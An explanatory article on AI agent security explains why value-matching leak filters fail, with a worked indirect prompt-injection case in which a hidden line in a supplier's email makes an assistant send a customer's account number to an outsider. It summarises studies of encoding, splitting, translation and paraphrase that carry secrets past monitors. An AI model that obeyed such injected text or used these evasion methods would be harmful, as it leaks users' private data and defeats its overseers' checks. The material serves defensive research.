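# Why value-matching data-leak filters fail against reworded or encoded data, and how planner-based designs aim to close the gap

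## How an AI agent can be made to leak data

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that can call tools and read their results. The tools are functions that a surrounding program provides, such as searching an inbox, opening a customer record, sending an email or fetching a web page. Companies connect agents to their mail, calendars and databases so that one typed request can replace a series of manual steps. But an agent that can open private records, read text from strangers and send messages can also send those records to a stranger, and anyone whose text it reads can try to make it do so.

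Security engineers have two broad defenses against data leaks. The first is to search each outgoing message for the sensitive value, such as an account number, and block the message if the value is there. The second is to design the agent so that private data stays labeled wherever it goes and untrusted text never reaches the component that decides on actions.

Researchers have found such leaks in commercial products. In June 2025 the firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, that let an outsider steal confidential data by sending an email. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it as the first known use of the technique to extract data from a production AI system. Eighteen months later, Simonovich (2026) described in *ReLeak* three more ways to steal data from the same product, none of which needed a click from the victim.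 Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft has patched all three and that the security company that found them knows of no affected customers. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human users.

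### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of the loop that an AI agent runs. At each turn, a program sends the model the whole conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a reply for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with chosen arguments. The program decides whether to accept the request and, if it does, runs the function itself. It then adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a reply for the user.

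For example, an assistant at a small company might hold a customer's ten-digit account number because the user opened that customer's record earlier in the session. The user now asks it to summarise a supplier's latest email and send the summary to a manager, which doesn't require the account number. But the email contains an instruction, invisible to a human reader, to send the number to an outside address. The attacker is whoever wrote that instruction, either the supplier or someone who has taken over the supplier's mailbox. The run then goes as follows.

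1. The program sends the model the user's request, the earlier conversation (with the account number in it) and the list of tools.
2. The model requests a call to the email-reading tool. The program runs it and adds the full text of the email, hidden line included, to the conversation.
3. The program queries the model again. If the model ignores the hidden line, it writes a summary and requests one email, to the manager. If it obeys, it also requests an email to the outsider with the account number in the body.
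4. The program sends whatever the model requested and adds a confirmation to the conversation, and the model tells the user that the summary is on its way.

The user may notice nothing, since the manager gets a perfectly good summary in both cases.

The planner is the component that chooses which tools to call and in what order. In the basic design that Costa and colleagues describe, it only forwards the conversation to the model and passes on any tool call the model requests. So any text that influences the model also influences the plan, and in step 3 that text includes a stranger's email.

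### Why text in an email can act as an instruction

Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the model may obey them as if the user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) gave an early account of the attack and argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an external source the agent consults. The attack works when text from the source influences the agent's behaviour, even though the source has no authority to direct the agent.

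Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries largely solved it by sending the user's input to the database separately, so that the database can never interpret it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no place to put such a barrier. A model receives one sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process separates instructions from quoted text.

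Developers try to supply this separation by wrapping each part of the conversation in markers that show whether it came from the developer, the user, the model or a tool, and by training models to give tool results no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how strongly these markers affect the model's internal representation of text. They wrapped identical passages in different markers and trained a classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. They then applied the classifier to a conversation in which every line carried the user's marker. Despite this marker, the classifier gave passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 2% for user text. This confusion also predicted leaks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the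 success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Where an instruction appears also affects whether a model follows it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and varied only how each one arrived. When the models had to pick a tool or a file to write, they followed a policy less often if it came first in the operator's own message than if the same words came first in a labelled user message. The gap appeared in every model and ranged from roughly 6 to 49 percentage points. The instructions were harmless and the models were smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a real attack succeeds. They suggest, however, that putting a policy in the operator's message is weak protection by itself.

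Training has made crude attacks unreliable. In one of the agent tests by Ye and colleagues, plain injected commands succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where they succeeded 26% of the time. But an attacker can send many emails and try many wordings. If a model has to recognise an attack to refuse it, refusing one wording doesn't guarantee that it will refuse the next.

### Sources, sinks and labels

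A source is a tool that brings data in, such as the customer database or the inbox in the example. A sink is a tool whose call can send data out or have some other consequential effect, such as the email-sending tool. Some tools are both. A tool that fetches web pages brings text in, but it also sends a request to whoever runs the site, and the requested address can contain data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) bases a formal analysis on a similar case, in which an agent asked only to summarise an email leaks the user's account number by fetching a web address that contains it, without sending a message in the ordinary sense.

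Labels are marks on data, and they come in two kinds. A confidentiality label records who may read the data. The account number, for example, might be labeled "user and manager only". An integrity label records how far to trust the data's origin. The company's own customer record is trusted, but the supplier's email is untrusted, even if the supplier is friendly.

Labels become useful when data mixes, because there is a fixed rule for combining them. Costa and colleagues write a confidentiality label as a set of permitted readers. Anything derived from two pieces of data may go only to people allowed to read both, so the new label is the intersection of the two sets. Suppose the user, the manager and the supplier may all read the supplier's email. A text that draws on both the email and the account number then gets the label

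{user, manager} ∩ {user, manager, supplier} = {user, manager}.

When tracking integrity, a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. Since nobody can reliably tell which parts of a conversation shaped a model's output, the cautious approach is to treat the output as derived from everything the model read.

Data can leak through explicit or implicit flows. An explicit flow copies or transforms the data into an output, as when the assistant emails the account number to the outsider, whether in digits or spelled out in words. An implicit flow reveals information through the agent's choice of action. Suppose the assistant accepts a meeting invitation from the outsider if the account number ends in an even digit and declines it otherwise. The outsider can then learn whether the last digit is even from a reply that contains no part of the number. Implicit flows usually leak only a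 fact or so per action, but they are much harder to rule out.

### What the attacker can do

Any claim that a defence works depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker controls and sees. Here, the attacker writes some of the content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and sees only the outgoing calls that reach an address or server under the attacker's control. The attacker does not control the user, the tools or the system's code, and cannot see the conversation between the program and the model.

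Dongol assumes a stronger attacker, who can choose which pieces of untrusted text the model obeys, and when. Real attackers have less control than that, but the assumption is useful for judging a defence because a design that holds up under it does not rely on the model to ignore malicious instructions. Dongol also separates attackers by what they can observe. The weakest sees only the contents and order of the messages that arrive. A stronger one can also time them, and another can see which requests the system refused, perhaps through an error message. Each extra observation creates more opportunities for implicit flows.

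A user's own calendar is an untrusted source if it accepts invitations from outsiders. Showing the user a reply counts as an outgoing call if the reply loads an image from the attacker's server. The threat model excludes malicious tools and plain mistakes, though Costa and colleagues point out that a language model can misread a request and leak data with no attacker involved.

Useful agents disclose information all the time, so a leak has to be defined. Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary one that carries out the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. Anything the real agent discloses that the imaginary one would not is a leak. If the user has told an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, a stranger who receives the calendar has only what an honest request would have produced. A password-reset code in the same reply would be a leak, because no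 honest request would have produced it. In the account-number case, the imaginary agent sends the outsider nothing, so any digit the outsider receives is a leak.

### Where a defence can act

The earliest place to defend an agent is the text its planner reads. The program can mark the email as data, strip out anything that looks like an instruction, or keep the text away from the planner altogether. Marking and stripping help but don't solve the problem. David C warns against blocking known attack phrases because an attacker can reword them endlessly, and Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to their target got past twelve recent defences. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter position: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, its design must make it impossible for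 that input to trigger a consequential action.

A defence can also track data as it moves. The account number gets a label listing its permitted readers when it leaves the customer database, and anything the model writes afterwards inherits that label, however it is worded. Costa and colleagues give two rules that a program can check before each tool call. The confidentiality rule requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the data, so it blocks the email to the outsider and allows the manager's summary. The integrity rule allows a consequential call only if no untrusted data influenced it. In the basic design, the planner has read the supplier's email, so this rule blocks both messages, including the one the user asked for.

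The program can search an outgoing call for the account number, as a value-matching filter does, or ask the user to approve the call. It can also withdraw the sending tool as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol proves that this stops injected calls, provided the withdrawal happens no later than the first untrusted read. But a task that has to send something after reading the email can then no longer finish. User approval lets such a task finish but relies on the user's attention, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect to fail when people are tired or overloaded. The approval must also cover the exact message, because if the user approves only "one email", the injected call can use up that permission first.

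Finally, the program can restrict where the agent sends data. Because the user named the manager as the recipient, the program can fix that address before the agent opens the supplier's email and refuse all others. In the example, this is enough to stop the agent from emailing the account number to the outsider, but it does not control what the permitted message contains. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that follows a fixed plan to send the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar cannot change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email. If the user had asked for a reply to the supplier instead of a summary for the manager, the agent could have sent the account number in an approved message to an approved address, and only a check on the contents or their label could have stopped it.

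## How value-matching filters work and what they catch

A value-matching filter sits between the model and its tools and searches each outgoing call for registered sensitive values or close textual matches. Before AI agents existed, companies used similar checks to find confidential text in outgoing documents and to hide passwords in software logs.

### The basic rule

In the example of the supplier's email, a filter would protect the customer's account number in four steps.

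1. **Register.** When the database tool returns the record, the program adds the account number to a list of sensitive values. A developer has to decide beforehand which tools and fields count as sensitive.
2. **Normalise.** The filter converts the value to a standard form, for instance lower case with spaces and hyphens removed. "4821 077 365" and "4821-077-365" then become the same string.
3. **Search.** When the model requests a call to a sink, the filter normalises every argument in the same way and looks for each registered value. It has to search all the arguments, because a subject line or a web address can carry the number as easily as the body of an email.
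4. **Decide.** If the filter finds a match, the program refuses the call or asks the user whether to go ahead.

Let R be the set of registered values, N the normalising function and a₁, …, aₖ the arguments of the call. The rule is then:

block the call if, for some v in R and some i, N(v) is a substring of N(aᵢ).

The filter allows the summary for the manager and blocks the email carrying the account number to the outsider, whether the model was obeying a hidden instruction or had misread the user's request.

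This bare rule ignores the recipient, so it would also block the call if the user had asked the assistant to send the number to the manager. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that avoids this by keeping a list of permitted purposes, destinations and argument fields for each protected value. The monitor blocks a match only if the use falls outside that list. It takes the destination from the tool's registration and the purpose from the current task, never from text the model has written or read, so a claim in an email that auditors need the account number can't change the decision. If the monitor prompts the user for approval, the approval is tied to a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete call, and changing any argument cancels it.

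### Other things to match

Some filters look for the format of a secret instead of a registered value. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* (2026) denies any tool call with an argument that fits a known credential format, such as an Amazon access key or a private encryption key. This works even for a credential that nobody registered, such as one the agent found in an old file. GitHub's *Secret security* describes the same approach, combining pattern matching with validation and letting customers write their own patterns. The patterns need upkeep, as the trade-press report *GitHub adds 37 new secret detectors in March* illustrates. They also work less well for secrets without a distinctive format. A ten-digit account number looks like many phone numbers, so a pattern broad enough to catch the account number would flag those phone numbers too.

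A developer can also plant fake credentials, known as canaries or honeytokens, in the text the model reads. No legitimate task uses them, so one that turns up in an output is strong evidence of a leak. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, calculate the chance of catching an attacker who takes one credential at random. With m real credentials, k fakes and a probability β that the filter misses a leaked fake,

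P(detection) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β).

With one real key, three fake keys and a 1% miss rate, the filter catches the attacker about 74% of the time. This estimate doesn't hold if the attacker can tell from the surrounding text which key is real and ask for that one. In a small test on text replies, not tool calls, the check for fake keys added about 2 milliseconds and raised no false alarms, but it caught only 30% of a mixed set of attacks.

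For long secrets, such as a confidential report or a developer's instructions to the model, the filter looks for shared fragments, because a search for the whole text would miss a partial leak. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that returned an empty reply whenever the model's output shared five consecutive words with the secret instructions. Without the filter, a simple attack on three models, including GPT-4, recovered 86% to 94% of the instructions at least approximately. The filter cut that attack's success rate to 0%, but modified attacks that asked for altered output did much better.

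Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, use a filter that blocks a reply if it contains the whole secret or any chunk of it longer than an adjustable threshold. Lowering the threshold catches shorter fragments but also blocks more replies that happen to share a harmless phrase with the secret. They tried three attacks on five models and three sets of instructions, and the filter held the success rate below 5% in 40 of the 45 combinations. In the worst case, an attack on the open-weight model Llama-3 succeeded 32% of the time, down from 67% without the filter. They counted an attack as successful if the output was close enough in meaning to the secret, so their figures can include some leaks that weren't word for word.

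Document fingerprinting applies the same idea to a company's files. A program stores signatures of confidential text and compares outgoing content with them. In *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting*, Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai (2013) identified two weaknesses. Rephrased text gets past the match, and programs usually fingerprint the whole document, including the parts that aren't confidential. For example, the standard clauses of a secret contract also appear in many public contracts. Shapira and colleagues proposed matching sorted groups of words with gaps allowed between them, which tolerates some rewording.

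A filter can also look for altered copies of a value. When GitHub hides secrets in the logs of automated jobs, it searches for the exact value and for common encodings such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. GitHub warns in its documentation that this isn't guaranteed to work, because a value can be transformed in many other ways. The monitor that Dong and colleagues describe can also catch values derived from private data. If a company's software converts an income of $175,000 into the customer tier "premium", the monitor can treat "premium" as private too and block it in a marketing call, but the developer has to list each conversion in advance.

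Taint tracking automates part of this work by marking data at its source and carrying the mark to whatever is derived from it. If the agent passes a private file to a summarising tool, the program marks the summary as well. *ChainCaps* (2026) gives each value x a set B(x) of permitted uses. When a tool t produces an output y from inputs x₁, …, xₖ, the output gets

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

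where Pass(t) is the set of uses that the tool itself allows through. The summary can't go anywhere that the file couldn't. This rule works for tools because the program can observe what goes in and what comes out. Text that the model composes from the conversation has no such record, so *ChainCaps* applies one combined restriction to everything in the model's context, much like the labels described earlier. A monitor that only attaches marks to particular strings has nothing to fall back on when the model writes a new one.

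### The case for value matching

These filters are appealing largely because models often leak data word for word. Dong and colleagues gave five models an invented customer profile and asked for a neutral product offer. Most of the prompts contained a memo claiming that the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation were needed for a review. The models copied at least one of these values word for word into the proposed tool call in 60 of 120 sessions. They copied 195 values in those 60 sessions, an average of 3.25 of the four. Even when the instructions banned using the values for that purpose and gave that ban priority over any memo, the models copied them in 8 of 30 sessions.

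A filter that had registered those values could have matched every copy. The study's main count included only verbatim copies, however, so it can't show what share of all leaks such a filter would stop. A separate test of two models looked for a subtler leak, in which a customer's income changed the product tier on offer without appearing in the call, and found none in 60 calls. Dong and colleagues also ran their monitor on recorded calls, and it blocked all 21 forbidden ones and allowed all three authorised ones. That is too few to estimate an error rate, but in these calls the monitor did distinguish permitted uses of an occupation from forbidden ones.

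Supporters can also cite a much larger experiment in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built an automated attacker that learned from its failures and used it against a chatbot with three secrets in its instructions. Every defence that relied on the chatbot to protect the secrets failed within 300 rounds of ten attacks each. With a filter that blocked replies containing text from the instructions, the researchers detected no leaks in 15,000 attacks. When they removed the filter from a combination of defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, though none of the leaks was severe.

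Deep and colleagues argue that the filter held because the list of secrets is finite, even though an attacker can phrase a request in endless ways. A clever prompt may get a model to reveal a password, but a substring search will still catch the password if it appears verbatim. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program that scored the attacks also searched for substrings. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret could have passed the filter without being counted. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems. The experiment covered chatbot replies, not tool calls.

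A company can also add value matching to an existing agent without retraining the model or redesigning the planner, because the filter needs only the registered values and the proposed call. The same call always produces the same decision, and an auditor can check which string caused a block. A string search takes less computation than asking another model to review every call.

GitHub already uses such a check on agents. Its server lets agents work on code stored with the company through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that this server would scan the inputs of all tool calls involving public repositories, block any call containing an exposed secret, and let most users override the block. According to GitHub's current documentation, the protection is on by default and also covers private repositories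 whose owners pay for its security product. In May 2026, GitHub (2026) announced the general availability of a related tool that lets a coding agent check code for secrets before saving it to a repository.

GitHub presents the 2025 feature as a defence against prompt injection but says it won't stop leaks of non-secret data or leaks through channels it doesn't scan. A customer's home address, for instance, could get through because it doesn't look like a credential. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of agent security, similarly treats pattern filters as a fail-safe that catches clear violations but can't prevent subtle evasions.

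### False alarms

A filter that blocks too many harmless calls soon becomes useless, because people switch it off or approve everything. How often this happens depends mostly on the length of the registered values. Suppose that the filter has registered r random codes of L digits each, and that an outgoing text contains n positions at which a run of L random digits could begin. The expected number of chance matches is

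E = r × n / 10ᴸ.

For one four-digit code and a text with 2,000 positions, the expected number of chance matches is 2,000 / 10,000 = 0.2, so the filter would raise a false alarm on roughly one such text in six. With 50 registered codes, it would find about ten chance matches per text. For a single ten-digit account number, the expected number is 0.0000002, or one match in five million texts.

Real digits aren't random, which usually makes chance matches on short codes more common. A door code of 2026 would match almost any email that gave a date in that year. One remedy is to match only complete numbers, as Dong and colleagues do when checking for a person's age, so that 34 doesn't match inside 13475. But this conflicts with normalisation. If the filter removes spaces to catch an account number written in groups, it also joins neighbouring numbers, so it can no longer tell where each one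 starts and ends. A sensible design would remove spaces only when searching for long values.

Another remedy is a minimum length. GitLab, another code-hosting service, hides a secret in its logs only if the secret has at least eight characters, according to the proposed change *Identify masked variable output clearly*. By the formula above, an eight-digit number would produce 0.00002 chance matches in the same 2,000 positions. However, secrets shorter than the minimum get no protection.

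Ordinary words, like short numbers, cause false matches. A filter that registers a customer's occupation as "teacher" will block any message that contains that word, unless it also checks the destination and the field. In tests by Chauhan and Revankar, a simple substring detector flagged 8% of harmless cases, while the search for planted fakes flagged none.

*Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, July 2026) gives a more extreme example. It introduces SkillSec-Eval, a set of security tests for skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and tools that an agent can look up and run. In one experiment, rules that searched for strings such as "post", "http" and "secret" screened skills before the agent could choose among them. The rules rejected 158 of 177 benign skills, and the agent's chance of finding the right skill among its top five results fell to about 6%, from about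 63% in most of the undefended tests. These rules looked for common words rather than registered private values, so the result isn't a false-alarm rate for the filters described above. It does show that substring rules can become unusable when the strings are short and common.

### A test of five kinds of attack

Badhe and colleagues ran a separate experiment on a runtime monitor called LifecycleGuard, which combines value matching with taint tracking. The monitor checks each tool call before and after it runs. When a sensitive tool returns data, the monitor adds that data to a list of tainted values. If the agent passes a tainted value to a tool that transforms it, such as a summariser, the monitor adds the result to the list too. It blocks any call to an untrusted sink if an argument contains a tainted string. A separate rule requires human approval for destructive actions such as deleting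 a file.

The experiment used 250 attack workflows in five classes of 50. Without the monitor, all 250 reached their target.

| Class of attack | What happens | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe composition | Skills that are harmless separately combine to send private data out | 50 of 50 |
| Information-flow violation | Private data passes from a sensitive source to an untrusted sink | 50 of 50 |
| Data exfiltration | A tracked tool transforms the data before it goes out | 50 of 50 |
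| Unauthorised tool call | The agent tries to delete a file without approval | 50 of 50 |
| Semantic taint evasion | The model paraphrases the data internally before sending it | 0 of 50 |

LifecycleGuard stopped all 150 attacks in the three classes with explicit flows that it could track, and all 50 unauthorised tool calls. It stopped none of the 50 attacks in which the model reworded the data itself, because it had no chance to record the new wording. A summarising tool returns its output to the program, which can add the new wording to the list. But when the model paraphrases the data in its own context, no tool call takes place, so the new wording first reaches the monitor in the outgoing email and matches nothing on the list.

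The overall figure of 80% blocked has little meaning outside the experiment, because it depends on Badhe and colleagues' choice of five equal-sized classes. If half of the workflows had used internal paraphrasing, the same monitor would have scored 50%. The four tools (for reading a protected file, summarising text, sending email and deleting a file) were also mock versions, and the test harness was deterministic, so it gave the same result each time. The 50 failures are therefore closer to one demonstration repeated 50 times than to 50 independent trials. They show a limit built into the method, but they don't measure how often real agents paraphrase private data or how often real attackers succeed. The perfect scores need the same caution, since they confirm only that the monitor follows its rules on the flows it was built to track.

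## Why rewording, encoding and splitting defeat the match

An outgoing call leaks a value if the receiver can recover the value from it, but a value-matching filter checks only the text. If the hidden line in the supplier's email makes the assistant write out the customer's account number in words, the filter finds no match for "4821077365" in the outgoing email, but anyone who reads the email can still work out the number.

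This gap matters mainly when an attacker writes the instructions, because the attacker can tell the model to encode the value, split it across several calls or reword it. A model that copies a value by mistake is unlikely to disguise it.

### The argument from recoverability

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) state the argument formally. They distinguish syntactic checks, which look for patterns in a string, from semantic checks, which evaluate what the string means. A value-matching filter is a syntactic check. It always gives a definite answer, but a string can pass it and still carry disguised forbidden content. They therefore ask what a semantic check would have to do to catch that content.

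Let x be a forbidden output and g a reversible transformation, such as a cipher. A receiver who can undo g learns as much from g(x) as from x, so the check has to forbid g(x) too. Now assume that the model can carry out any transformation it is told to, and that the check has no way of knowing which ones the receiver can undo. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the set P of permitted outputs must then satisfy

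P ∈ {∅, Σⁿ},

where Σⁿ is the set of all strings up to some length n. In other words, the check must forbid everything or permit everything. To see why, suppose that it permits some string z and forbids some string y. Some reversible transformation turns y into z. The model may have applied it, in which case a receiver who sees z can recover y. The check should therefore have forbidden z, which contradicts the assumption.

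The theorem limits what a check on outputs can guarantee, but it doesn't predict how often attacks succeed. Real models make mistakes when they encode text. An attacker who doesn't know the account number can't design a code that turns it into a chosen harmless sentence, so they need a rule that works on any number. The proof also covers only checks that look at nothing but the output. A monitor that also read the supplier's email might find the rule there, though Glukhov and colleagues expect such monitors to have other weaknesses. The condition about the receiver is easy to meet, since whoever writes the hidden instruction chooses the transformation and knows how to undo it.

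### Encoding

An encoding replaces the value with another string that a fixed rule can turn back into the original. Base64 is a public standard, so a filter can be built to check for it. But an attacker can use an equally simple private rule, such as pairing each digit with a replacement digit. There are 10! = 3,628,800 such pairings, and the attacker needs only one. The filter has the account number but not the pairing needed to decode the output.

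The attack then depends on whether the model can apply the rule without errors. In 2023, *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* tested this against its five-word-overlap filter, which had stopped verbatim copies of secret instructions. The disguises were a symbol inserted between words and a simple substitution cipher. An attack counted as successful if it recovered at least 90% of the tokens in the instructions. The table shows averages over three sets of instructions.

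| Model | Original attack, no filter | Disguised output, filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 68% | 0.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | 94% | 35% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 95% | 72% |

The filter stopped nearly every leak from Alpaca, the weakest of the three models, because Alpaca couldn't follow the instruction to alter its output. It failed more often on the models that followed instructions better. Most of the successful attacks used inserted symbols, since none of the models could apply the cipher effectively. Removing stray symbols before matching would have stopped those attacks, so the 72% is the result for a bare filter, not for the best one a developer could build. The three models also come from different families, so capability may not be the only reason their results differed. Still, the result is a bad sign for filters, because they were helped in 2023 by the models' difficulty altering their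 output, and models have improved greatly since then.

A model might still refuse to encode a secret. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, tested such refusals in seven models, with no output filter. They used 46 sets of confidential instructions that the models had refused to reveal when asked directly. After checking that a model could produce a particular format, they asked for the instructions in that format. A separate model judged the replies and counted any fragment or paraphrase as a leak. They repeated the test after "hardening", in which a reasoning model rewrote the instructions as explicit rules against disclosure. The ranges below run from the model that leaked least to the one that leaked most.

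| Type of format | Examples | Leaks before hardening | Leaks after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured text | YAML, JSON | 54–98% | 11–76% |
| Logs and protocols | System logs, web headers | 34–98% | 1–80% |
| Altered characters | Base64, letter substitution | 21–78% | 1–78% |
| Symbol systems | Morse code, emoji | 0–30% | 0–20% |

These rates are better for comparing formats than models. For four models, the rate for each type of format is well above the average of the individual formats the study lists, while for the other three it equals that average. Before hardening, though, structured text and logs leaked more than altered characters in every model, and symbol systems leaked least.

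A value-matching filter would catch many of the replies that the models gave most readily, because structured text can leave a password intact. Base64 hides the password from an exact search, but the models leaked through it in only 4% to 26% of cases before hardening and at most 4% afterwards. Hardened instructions and a filter can therefore cover some of each other's gaps, but not all. A simple letter-shifting cipher still worked up to 26% of the time after hardening, and Sahu and colleagues used one fixed request, whereas a real attacker could try many.

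Attackers can also use encryption to hide the malicious instructions they send to an AI assistant. They used this method against xAI's Grok to steal users' chats and other personal information, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026).

### Splitting

Suppose that a filter blocks any call that shares at least n consecutive characters with a registered value, and that it judges each call alone. A piece of n − 1 characters passes. An attacker can therefore extract a value of length L in

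⌈L / (n − 1)⌉ calls,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the filter looks for all ten digits of the account number, two calls are enough.

The defender can lower n, but false alarms then rise quickly. A ten-digit number contains 11 − n runs of n digits, and each run can turn up by chance in a harmless text. Like the earlier estimate of false alarms, the table assumes random digits and 2,000 positions where a match could begin.

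| Digits needed for a match | Calls the attacker needs | Expected chance matches per text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.0000002 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 |

Lowering the threshold from five digits to four means the attacker needs one extra call, but the defender gets about twelve times as many false matches.

Glukhov and colleagues describe the extreme case of splitting, in which the model sends a secret one bit at a time. If a check permits just two outputs, the model can use one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. A ten-digit number would take 34 calls, because 2³⁴ is the first power of two above 10¹⁰. This is an implicit flow, since neither output need contain any part of the number.

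They also point out a practical limit on attacks that assemble forbidden text from permitted pieces. Someone who asks a chatbot for single letters learns nothing, because they must already know which letters to request. This limit doesn't protect the account number, because the model has the number in its context and can select the pieces itself. The attacker only has to put them in order.

Splitting makes an attack less reliable. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on a small open-weight model to summarise web pages that contained hidden instructions. In 240 runs, the instructions told the agent to send a secret in one request, and in another 240 to send it in four pieces. At least one request reached the attacker's server in 238 of the single-request runs, but only 185 of the split runs. The share of runs in which the first request exposed sensitive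 data fell from 97% to 26%.

The 185 is an upper limit on complete thefts, because a run counted even if only one piece arrived. Lan and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the model having to track the pieces over several calls. They expect models with better reasoning to carry out such multi-step instructions more easily, so this protection may not last.

### Rewording

Encoding and splitting preserve the exact value, but the receiver must know the encoding rule or the order of the pieces to rebuild it. Rewording can convey the same fact without either. Suppose a medical note records that a patient is HIV-positive and takes antiretroviral drugs. An agent could write to the patient's employer that she needs daily pills to control the virus that causes AIDS. The employer would understand this without decoding anything, but a filter that looks for "HIV-positive" and "antiretroviral"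 would miss it because the message contains neither term.

Reworded data can still do harm when some detail is lost. "A serious long-term infection" is vaguer than the diagnosis but could still lead to the patient losing her job. Rewording can also happen without an attacker, because a model that summarises a file will routinely reword it.

A ten-digit account number is arbitrary and has no meaning to paraphrase, so any text that conveys all ten digits is an encoding. Value matching therefore suits passwords and account numbers much better than diagnoses, salaries or business plans.

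Translation falls between encoding and rewording. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* reports that a request in Japanese extracted the secret instructions of Microsoft's Bing Chat, although the same request in English failed. The researchers think the English version probably triggered a filter for verbatim copies. They translated the output back into English with an ordinary translation service. When they used the same method on Claude 3 Sonnet, the result was close to a public copy of its instructions, with three sentences missing and one extra. An English-only filter has little to match in a translated reply, and the attacker needs no secret code to read it.

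*A False Sense of Privacy* (2025) found the same gap between words and meaning in sanitised medical records. Methods that removed names and other identifiers changed the wording more than the meaning, so measures based on shared words overstated the privacy gained. An attacker could still re-identify the records and infer medical conditions and histories of substance use. The study did not cover agents' tool calls, but a filter that relies on shared words likewise misses private information when only the wording changes.

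Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, call a related problem semantic laundering. Let T(t) be the set of security marks on a text t, and let φ be a rewriting by a language model, such as a summary or translation. Semantic laundering occurs when

T(φ(t)) ⊂ T(t)

even though the meaning survives. The rewritten text has then lost at least one of its marks. In their example, an engineer's note mentions a bug in the login system of Project Titan, which is secret. One rewriting replaces the name with "flagship project", and the next reads only "Improved login security". A system that assigns marks by looking for keywords may find none in the last version.

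The formula describes the loss of a mark, which isn't always a leak. A customer who reads "Improved login security" can't tell that Project Titan exists, so the final version arguably no longer needs its mark. The HIV example is more clearly a leak, because the sensitive fact survives in full. Telling the two cases apart requires a judgement about meaning, which a keyword search can't make. Wu and Gong avoid that judgement by tying marks to the data's origin, and accept that this will sometimes block harmless text.

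They also tested keyword matching on 200 simulated company workflows. It blocked 77 of the 160 that broke a policy and none of the 40 legitimate ones. But rewording doesn't account for all the misses. The benchmark deliberately omitted markers such as "Confidential", and keyword matching caught 65% of direct leaks and the same share of leaks that passed through several agents. The tests by Badhe and colleagues, in which all 50 internal paraphrases got past the monitor, better isolate the effect of rewording.

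### Decoding before matching

A filter can counter encoding by decoding Base64, converting number words to digits and reversing other common transformations before it searches. For long values this adds few false alarms. Trying T transformations that all give different results multiplies the expected number of chance matches by roughly T. Twenty transformations raise the figure for one account number from 0.0000002 to 0.000004 per text, which is still negligible. But trying all 3,628,800 digit pairings would produce an average of about 0.7 chance matches per text, which would make the filter useless while covering only one small family of codes. The theorem by Glukhov and colleagues describes the extreme case, in which a filter that allows for every possible code has to block every message.

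*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest that tested this kind of filter. Teams built defences for a chatbot that held a six-character secret, then attacked one another's defences. Each defence could combine written instructions, a filter program and a second language model that edited the output. Teams submitted 72 defences, and the organisers accepted 44 after testing whether the chatbot remained useful. One of the three winning defences removed Base64, Base32 and hexadecimal copies of the secret as well as the secret itself, and another winner removed letter-by-letter copies.

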